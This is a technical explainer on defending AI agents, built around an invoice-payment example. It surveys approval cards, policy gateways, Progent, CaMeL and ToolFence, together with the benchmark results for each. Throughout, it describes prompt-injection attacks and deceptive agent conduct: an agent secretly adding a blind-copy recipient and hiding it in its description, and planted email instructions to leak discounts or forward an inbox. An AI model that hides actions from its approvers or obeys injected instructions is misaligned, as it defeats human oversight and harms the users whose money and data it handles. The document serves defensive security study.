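Binding an approval to an exact action doesn't ensure that the approver understands the action. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes the email without mentioning the copy. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had generated from the call, because the card listed both recipients.

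The researchers then tested the difference on a larger scale by replaying 609 combinations of ordinary tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested something else, and the approver was a program that compared the display with the task. The attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the agent wrote the display, and 3 per cent of the time with the generated card. All the attacks that still succeeded with the card were actions that the company's policy allowed without approval.

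That program compares every detail, so it is a better approver than any person. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible. ASU's card shows the explanation in a box marked as untrusted, but the card made no difference for this approver. The success rate fell from 54 to 5 per cent only when the researchers removed the box. A company can avoid this problem by leaving the agent's explanation off the card.

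For the test with language models, the researchers wrote 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models came from nine vendors and included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4.

| | Agent's description | Card generated from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model caught at least 90 per cent of attacks with the card, but none caught more than 52 per cent with the agent's description. This matters because some coding agents already send approvals to a model instead of a person.

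The 16 per cent refusal rate for harmless requests is probably higher than it would be in real use. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled many messages with placeholder text such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card. The models cited this text in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The rate also varied between models, with Gemini 4 refusing none of the harmless requests and GPT-6 Luna Pro refusing 39 per cent.

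The study involved no human subjects, so it doesn't show how often people would catch these attacks. It also found no measurable benefit from putting the card on a separate phone. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well in nearly every test, and the few differences had another cause. But the study didn't simulate an intruder who controlled that computer's display, which is the attack a separate phone is meant to stop. The phone also provides a signature that an auditor can check later.

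An agent could still obtain an approval by making many requests, even though ASU limits how many can wait for an answer and blocks an agent after three refusals. When a simulated person who sometimes missed details reviewed the requests, an agent that kept asking succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with these limits, compared with every trial without them.

### What different designs bind

Other designs also tie an approval to an action, but they cover different parts of it.

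| Design | What the approval covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ASU | A hash of the whole call, signed on the user's device | What the tool's own code does with the call |
| Verifiable Action Card | The recipient and the amount in a web form | Changes to other fields, such as a message |
| Consent Integrity | A hash of the exact action, such as a shell command | Effects that the software cannot work out from the command |
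| OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | Details such as payee and amount, attached to a token | Proof of what the user saw, and use of the token by another holder |

A malicious web page can label a button that sends money "Save draft". *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for agents that operate a web browser. The browser reads the recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit and displays them in its own interface, which the page cannot change. It checks both values again as the form goes out, and stops the submission if either has changed.

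In tests with 24 scenarios and several models, 78 per cent of attacks succeeded without a confirmation step. An ordinary confirmation based on the button's label reduced this only to 72 per cent. With the card, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 80 per cent without confirmation. The user in these tests was a program that refused every action the card marked as high-risk, so the result for attacks assumes a user who always heeds the warning.

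*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a set of conditions for coding agents called Consent Integrity. Trusted software must generate the approval prompt from the real action and include every fact relevant to security. The agent must not be able to alter or answer the prompt, and no other action may run under the approval. Weng built the part that analyses commands and binds the approval to a hash, but only assumed a secure display and a way to intercept every action.

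A shell command may reveal little about its effect. `python3 deploy.py` could do almost anything, depending on the script. Weng's software reads the script too, and prompts the user about anything it cannot interpret. It let 10.0 per cent of 1,330 potentially harmful commands through without a prompt. It also marked 87.0 per cent of 28,798 examples of normal commands as impossible to inspect. Adding more programs to its trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more harmful commands through.

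A narrow tool largely avoids this trade-off. The whole effect of `pay_invoice` fits into a few fields that a clerk can read without decoding. This is another advantage over a generic tool such as `odata_create`.

OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, which RFC 9396 defined in 2023, let a program request permission for a specific action instead of a general scope. The token for Weiss's payment run carried only the scope `payments:create`. A richer request could include these details:

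```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4800.00" },
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE89370400440532013000" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 7718"
}
```

The authorisation server can show Weiss these details before it issues the token, and the accounting application can refuse any payment that doesn't match them. Companies can combine this with a related standard, CIBA, which sends the approval request to the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the token is still a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, and that the details come from the software that makes the request. The company therefore has to make sure trusted software supplies the details and the accounting application accepts each token only once.

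This is practical for a company that already uses OAuth. Effect binding adds evidence that Weiss's own device signed the details, which matters more if she might later dispute a payment.

No design in the table would have caught the hidden recipient in the `postmark-mcp` package, because the tool's code added that recipient after receiving an ordinary call. Companies still have to review changed tools separately.

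### An accurate card for a bad payment

Suppose a fraudster poses as the paper supplier and persuades one of Weiss's colleagues to change the supplier's bank account in the supplier file. The next morning, the gateway reads the new account and puts it on the card. Weiss approves, her phone signs the correct hash, and the gateway sends €4,800 to the account on the card. The company loses the money even though every part of effect binding has worked.

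The card could have helped her catch the fraud by showing "first payment to this account, changed yesterday". She is unlikely to remember the supplier's account number, but that warning would give her a reason to phone the supplier. ASU similarly flags first-time recipients. The warning has to come from the company's records rather than from the agent, which might have read the fraudster's explanation for the change.

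People also approve actions that they could recognise as unwanted from the description. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each action was described in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

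One group of 34 people decided on every action separately. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request, or 40 per cent. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Without that item, the rate was 32 per cent. Twelve people let the assistant read their bank transactions. The money and data were imaginary, so people might be more careful with their own, but the result suggests that accurate descriptions are not enough.

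### Approval fatigue

People check each request less carefully when they receive too many, a problem known as approval fatigue. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, Weiss would spend 26 minutes a day approving 200 invoices, and she probably would not still be comparing account numbers by the end.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, not significantly different from the 67 per cent among the others. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared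 with 43 per cent of those who reported none. This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way.

These are developers' own estimates of their habits, and the sample is not representative. Finance staff may also behave differently. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without close review. The survey can't show that diffs caused this, but the association is relevant to the design of approval cards because it is consistent with the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

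*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

Letting people set rules in advance did not work well in Yan's experiment. A group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet people approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, because these people saw only the actions for which they had chosen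 "ask", and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. Even so, the result does not support the idea that fewer prompts alone make people more careful.

For another group, a model screened the actions first. It sent all seven out-of-scope actions and three legitimate ones to users, who approved 46 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. A good automated check may therefore be more effective if it stops a suspicious action, or sends it to someone with time to investigate, than if it prompts the same busy user again.

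### Which actions merit approval

The European payment rules also offer a precedent for when approval can be skipped. A bank must apply strong authentication when a customer adds a payee to their trusted list, but may skip it for payments to that payee afterwards. It must also apply it to the first in a series of payments with the same payee and amount, but may skip it for the rest. Online payments of up to €30 can also be exempt, until they reach €100 in total or five in a row. The rules thus focus on decisions that allow later payments without authentication, and limit how many small payments can be made between checks or how much they can add up to.

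The invoice agent could follow the same logic:

| Action | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|
| Pay a matched invoice to an account the company has paid before | No, within the payment limits |
| Make the first payment to a new or changed account | Yes |
| Make a payment that exceeds the user's limit or the daily total | Yes, someone with a higher limit |
| Renew a subscription that has no purchase order | Yes |

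Under this policy, invoice 7718 would normally need no approval, because the server has already checked it against the order. Weiss would see it only if something had changed, such as the supplier's bank account. If five per cent of 200 daily invoices needed her attention, she would have ten cards to read a day and could spend several minutes on each.

Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had similar preferences. Sixty-five per cent wanted agents to stop and check with them for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

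Requiring approval for fewer actions also carries risk. Kodathala and colleagues simulated people who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions with no approval prompts, 35 per cent with prompts for every action, and 31 per cent with prompts only for amounts and new payees. Under the last policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The researchers had to assume how quickly people tire of prompts, and the ranking of the policies depends on that assumption. A company should therefore remove a prompt only where another control, such as the match with the purchase order, covers the risk.

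If Weiss has to release a whole batch, the gateway can show her one card for all of it. The descriptor should list every supplier, account and amount, so that any change invalidates the approval. The card should put unusual payments at the top. She could then approve 40 payments with one signature, though she would probably read only a few of the lines.

Standing approvals save more time but can carry more risk. ASU lets a user approve similar actions in advance, with a fixed recipient and account, a maximum amount, a limit on the number of uses and an expiry time. In one simulated attack, standing approvals reduced the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero when the approver occasionally overlooked a detail, but raised it from 30 to 70 per cent when the approver often clicked without reading, because one careless click also approved the later actions.

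## Checking each call outside the model, keeping records and undoing damage

Under the approval policy for the invoice agent, about 190 of the 200 daily invoices would go through without a person looking at them, so software outside the model has to check those payments. The company can put this check in several places, and its location determines what information it can use and which requests can bypass it.

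### Four places for a check

A payment request travels over a network from the harness to the accounting application and may pass through a gateway on the way.

| Place | What a check there can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the conversation and every tool call the model writes | Requests from a script or another agent that bypasses the harness |
| Gateway | The user, the agent and all calls to the applications behind it | Tools built into the harness, such as a command line |
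| Application | The current records, and requests from every caller, including people | What the agent read elsewhere and why it made the request |
| Network | The destination and the amount of data | The content of encrypted requests, and harmful use of a permitted destination |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls against written rules. Developers can build it into the harness as a library or run it as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy needs no changes to the agent's code, but it misses tools built into the agent. The library covers those too, but requires adding a few lines of code.

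OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For a payment, that means the accounting application, the last system before the bank. A limit there also applies to a script that has obtained a credential or an agent not connected to the gateway. The application also has the latest records, whereas a gateway might confirm that invoice 7718 is unpaid just before another run pays it.

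If an application offers only a broad permission such as "create payments", a gateway can add narrower conditions. The company can also change a rule for all its agents in one place, and the gateway can compare calls to different applications, which no single application can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that verifies identity and authorisation for each request.

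A gateway is useful only if the agent has no other way in. The gateway should hold the application's credential, and the application should reject any agent request that doesn't come through the gateway. If the gateway breaks down, requests should fail, even though this stops the day's payments.

The company can check calls in more than one of these places. It could enforce amounts and reject duplicates in the accounting application, check the task's limits in the gateway, and block all other destinations at the network.

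### One decision, from request to verdict

Suppose that Marta Weiss starts the payment run on 4 December, and the model calls `pay_invoice` with the record number R-5512. Before forwarding the call, the gateway collects six inputs:

- **User:** Weiss, from the token.
- **Agent:** the invoice agent, also from the token.
- **Task:** today's payment run, from a record the gateway made when Weiss started it.
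- **Tool:** `pay_invoice`.
- **Arguments:** R-5512.
- **Current state:** the accounting application reports that R-5512 is invoice 7718, for €4,800. The invoice is unpaid and matches order 3302, and the company has paid this bank account before. Today's payments so far come to €150,000.

Only the tool and the argument come from the model. The gateway then applies a rule, here in plain language:

```text
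For pay_invoice:

REFUSE unless
    the agent is the invoice agent
    and the task is an open payment run
    and the invoice arrived on the day of the run
    and it matches an order that existed before the run began
    and it is unpaid, and the supplier is not blocked
    and the amount is at most €25,000

ASK A PERSON if
    the amount exceeds the user's own limit
    or today's payments, including this one, would exceed €250,000
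    or the supplier's bank account is new or has changed

Otherwise ALLOW.

For any tool without a rule: REFUSE.
```

The verdict for invoice 7718 is "allow". A matched invoice for €12,000 exceeds Weiss's €10,000 limit, so it goes to someone with a higher limit. A subscription renewal without an order fails the fourth condition, so the agent has to refer it to the finance team. With these conditions, software can test whether a call is within all three sets of limits: the user's, the agent's and the task's.

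A hidden instruction in a PDF might lead the model to choose a different invoice, but that invoice would still have to meet the same conditions. However, the rule depends on accurate records, so if someone has entered a false delivery, the gateway will treat the matching invoice as genuine.

### Why a decision made at start-up goes stale

Checking every call takes time, so developers may be tempted to check an agent's rights once, when it starts, and reuse the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk with a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and uses internal tools to look up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up.

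An intruder later takes over the scheduling component. The agent still relies on the stored decisions, so the intruder can use the agent to reach sensitive account-management functions. Poor separation between systems then lets the intruder move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The start-up check showed that the support agent could use the account tools, but it ran before any requests arrived, so it could not show whether a later change belonged to a customer's ticket. A check on each call could refuse any change unless the customer whose account would change has an open ticket. An intruder could still get through by waiting for a suitable ticket, so the billing and refund agents also need separate credentials and their own checks.

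The same problem can arise without an intruder. If Weiss moves to another department at noon, reusing a decision from nine o'clock would let the agent keep paying under her authority. The gateway can safely keep a copy of the rule, which seldom changes, but it should look up Weiss's rights, the invoice and the day's total each time.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Even a fresh check on every call can approve each step of a data leak. Suppose that the company adds two tools, `read_contract` and `email_supplier`, so that the agent can answer questions about payment terms. One run might then go as follows:

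1. The agent reads a supplier's email, which contains a hidden instruction to include the company's discounts with other suppliers in the reply.
2. It looks up the payment terms in several contracts, which also list those discounts.
3. It sends the supplier a polite reply with the discounts in it.

The agent may read email, read contracts and write to suppliers, and a separate rule allows each call. As in the Supabase demonstration, the harm comes from combining them. OpenAI therefore advises companies to review tools alone and in combination, and to test the combinations as part of their security work. In its second example, a command line and unrestricted internet access can together bypass higher-level controls.

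As a simple defence, the gateway can keep two flags for each task. It sets one when the agent reads confidential data and the other when the agent reads text from outside. Once both are set, a person must approve any message to an outsider. This is safe but requires approval more often than necessary. Every reply to a supplier follows an email from that supplier, so a person would have to approve every reply for which the agent had read a contract, even if the reply contained nothing confidential.

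A narrower tool may avoid the problem. With `send_payment_terms`, the model would supply only a supplier number and the server would fill in that supplier's own terms and address, so the discounts could not end up in the message. This works for common questions but not for a reply that the agent has to write freely.

### Rules on tool calls: Progent

Writing rules by hand is practical for an agent that does the same job every day. A general assistant gets a new task each time, so Shi and colleagues have a language model write Progent's rules from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. For every call, Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

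In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The process is as follows:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a policy with those tools. This widens the agent's rights and needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only narrows the agent's rights.
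4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

To distinguish widening from narrowing, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

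A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A deceived model can therefore propose a dangerous rule but cannot put it into effect alone. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even assuming a careless user who accepted every request for wider rights. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues found that an agent protected by Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. The AgentCap paper later reported a loss of about 13 percentage points with the same model, so the loss may depend on the set-up.

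The 2026 review *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them. It also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not prevent misleading answers to the user. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the rights the task needs. For example, if the agent may email a supplier, a rule about recipients will not keep the discounts out of the message.

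### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, addresses that gap by recording the origin of each piece of data. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the company used it for the question about payment terms, the steps would be:

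1. The privileged model reads the task, which is to answer the supplier's question, and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, looks up the contract and sends a reply.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which extracts the question.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Anything derived from a labelled value inherits its labels.
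4. Before the reply goes out, the interpreter checks the labels. It refuses a message that contains another supplier's discount, because this recipient may not read that data.

A hidden instruction can change the text that the quarantined model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program. A reply would not need approval just because the agent had opened a contract, since the check depends on what went into the message.

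Early responses to CaMeL were enthusiastic. The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it looked like an important advance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, reported that it completed 67 per cent of tasks.

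*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply at a single moment and offer no natural way to state a rule about a whole run. A limit on the day's total would therefore need a separate mechanism.

Protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each agent ran CaMeL separately. One agent put text from a database into its instructions to another. The second agent treated everything it received as trusted, so a planted instruction got through. Their solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. If the invoice agent asks a purchasing agent about order 3302, the supplier's words should travel in the data channel.

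### What the newest tests found

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5, on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9 per cent without CaMeL to 0.2 per cent with it, and to zero with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without these defences, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are now too easy for some models.

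On AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These tests used CaMeL without its checks on data labels, so the results don't include the effect of those checks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, did test them, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the label checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only half as many tasks as it did without them. Their own agent, whose security rules have a computer-checked proof of correctness, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the agent's plan included a step that marked untrusted data as trusted. This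 is hard to avoid when a user tells an agent to pay whatever a file requests and an attacker has replaced the file. A false invoice sent from a supplier's real address poses the same problem.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) combines written rules with a simpler check on where data comes from. A model that reads only the user's request and the tool definitions decides which tools the task needs, where each sensitive argument must come from, at what stage the agent may use it and how often. Ordinary software then enforces these limits. If a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, ToolFence refuses a payment of the same amount to an account taken from another message.

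The researchers added these limits one at a time and tested them on 285 unauthorised requests. With a limit only on the tool, 89 per cent got through. This fell to 81 per cent when they also limited the source of the arguments, 41 per cent when they added the stage of the task, and 2 per cent when they added the number of uses. The researchers had created many of the wrong-stage and repeated requests themselves, so the size of each reduction reflects their mix of requests. The five requests that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

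Attackers succeeded much more often when they spread an instruction over many records and steps. On a benchmark of these long attacks, they succeeded against ToolFence in 20 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes these defences look more practical than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark do, and they include helpful instructions from outside, such as a web page that asks the user to log in first. The table compares results on the two benchmarks, without and with each system.

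| System | Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 2.0 points fewer |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 37.1% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |

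CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn means little, because it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 25.0 per cent of tasks under Progent and 51.7 per cent without it. These are older models, and the researchers had told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removes one way to resolve a doubtful step. The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller with stronger models, as it was on AssetOpsBench.

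The invoice agent's work is closer to AgentDojo's tasks than to AgentDyn's. Its steps are the same for every matched invoice, so developers can write the plan and the rules once and test them. A fixed plan would be far more limiting for an assistant that has to respond to whatever it finds, so the company may have to accept narrower access and more approvals for that assistant instead.

### Measuring what an agent could do

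OpenAI uses three measures to compare deployments before anything goes wrong. The reachable surface covers the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome that can occur before another independent decision.

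For the invoice agent, "before" means an administrator account, a tool that exposes the whole API and an open internet connection. "After" means the original four narrow tools, the payment rule above and a run that Weiss has started.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The whole ledger, payroll, suppliers' bank details, every API operation and any internet address | Purchase orders, incoming invoices, payments that match an order and the finance team's queue |
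| Effective blast radius | Stolen money, deleted records, changed bank details and leaked salaries | Payment of a false invoice that matches a real delivery, and misleading notes to the finance team |
| Maximum completed effect | The largest sum the bank will release | €250,000 in a day, in payments of at most €10,000 to accounts the company has paid before |

Most of the money in the last figure would go to suppliers the company owes anyway, because the payments must also match goods that its records show as delivered. With a specific figure, the finance director can decide whether to accept the risk or reduce it. A cap of €100,000 would cut the worst case by 60 per cent but send more payments to a person on busy days.

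Measuring only payments would miss part of the risk. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and the data could still leave by other routes. If the company gave the invoice agent `read_contract` and `email_supplier`, it would have to work out all three measures again.

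### A record that links the request to its effect

When a supplier complains about a payment, the company needs to trace it back to the person and the task. OpenAI's minimum for a log includes who started the work, the agent and task, the action and its destination, any approvals and policy decisions, and the actual effect. For invoice 7718, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
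| Time and trace number | 4 December 2026, 09:02:17, T-88121 |
| User | `marta.weiss` |
| Agent | `spiffe://example.com/agent/invoice`, version 3.4 |
| Task | Payment run of 4 December |
| Tool call and destination | `pay_invoice`, record R-5512, accounting application |
| Rule and verdict | Payment rule, version 14, allowed |
| Approval | Not required |
| Result | Bank confirmed `PAY-7718-1` |
| Effect | €4,800 to supplier S-2041, account ending in 3000 |

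If a person had approved the payment, the approval field would hold their name, the time and the hash of the effect descriptor. The rule's version matters because someone may change the rule before the complaint arrives.

The recorded result and effect of a payment should come from the bank and the accounting application, because a tool call proves only that the model requested the payment. An investigator has to distinguish an attempt that a control blocked from a payment that went through.

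The trace number connects entries from different systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that approve a payment together but each keep a fragmentary log, so nobody can tell which one caused an error. If every agent and application records the same trace number, the company can reconstruct the sequence of events, though it may still not know why a model made a particular choice.

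Agents should have no write access to these logs, and the agencies want any deletion of log entries to require a person's approval. The company should also limit what it logs, because a copy of every email and contract the agent read would make the log a target for thieves. OpenAI suggests storing references and decisions, with as little sensitive content as possible.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

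Suppose the finance team notices at 10:00 that the agent is paying the wrong invoices. Someone shuts down the harness, so the model makes no more requests. But the MCP server may have its own token, valid until 10:05, and 30 payments may already be queued for the bank.

Disabling the agent's identity first would leave a different gap. The authorisation server would issue no more tokens, but the harness would keep running, and the application would finish the requests it had already accepted. An application that checks a token's signature without contacting the authorisation server might also accept an existing token until it expired. As OpenAI points out, responders need to be able to do both. In this case, they would:

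1. Stop the run and any other agents it has started.
2. Disable the agent's identity and block `pay_invoice` at the gateway, so that tokens still in circulation are useless there.
3. Hold the payments in the queue and cancel the agent's standing approvals.
4. Compare the log with the bank's records to find out which payments went through.

OpenAI recommends practising such a response before giving an agent broad autonomy, and including a drill in which one of the agent's tools is compromised. A drill might show that nobody on the finance team has permission to hold the queue.

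### What the company can undo

The agencies recommend that companies classify agents' actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse. For the invoice agent, the options differ by type of effect.

**Deleted data.** The application can mark a record as deleted and keep it for a set period, as Railway now does with volumes for 48 hours. The agent's account must not be able to shorten that period or permanently delete the record before it ends. The company also needs backups under a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can reach, because the deletion at PocketOS affected the ordinary backups too. Restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made, so restoring an hourly copy loses much less than restoring one that is three months old. The company should also test that it can restore the backups.

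**Changed data.** A version history lets the company restore a supplier's old address in seconds, but it doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime, such as a delivery to the wrong warehouse.

**Payments.** The accounting application could hold routine payments for two hours before sending them to the bank, giving the finance team time to cancel them. Once a payment has gone out, the company has to ask for its money back, and a fraudster may already have moved it. A spending cap limits how much agents can spend before someone checks. It should apply to the combined spending of all agents that draw on the same budget, or five agents could each spend the full amount.

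A cap on tool calls and computing costs also helps. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw causes a group of agents to keep revising their plans and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. A limit on calls per task would interrupt such a loop.

If an agent leaks a password, the company can change it, but it can't make leaked prices, discounts, salaries or medical details secret again. The company therefore has to protect confidential data beforehand, by restricting what the agent can read and where it can send anything.

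### Delay, refusals and workarounds

The delay from these checks depends mainly on whether they use a model. In Li, Cao and Xiao's tests with Qwen3-max, an average AgentDojo task took 6.3 seconds without protection, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. If the same differences applied to 200 invoices a day, processed one after another, ToolFence would add about 13 minutes and CaMeL more than four hours. Such delays might be acceptable overnight, but not for a clerk waiting for an answer. The payment rule above needs only a few database lookups and no model, so it should add much less.

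Rules also need upkeep. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of APIs can end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They propose light checks for read-only actions, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and full checks for payments and other irreversible steps. This would save effort, but reading confidential records should require more than a light check, because it is the first step towards a leak.

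When a stricter control blocks legitimate work, the harm is harder to see. A clerk whose agent keeps rejecting valid invoices may paste them into a personal chatbot or give another agent her own login. The company then loses the payment rule, the log and the ability to revoke access. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens.

The company can reduce the risk by testing a new rule before enforcing it. For two weeks, the gateway could record what the rule would have refused while the existing controls still decide. If the rule would have refused 30 of 2,000 payments and 28 of those 30 were valid, it needs work. Once the rule is in force, the clerk should see which condition failed and who can grant an exception whenever a payment is refused. If exceptions take days, people will probably work around the rule.
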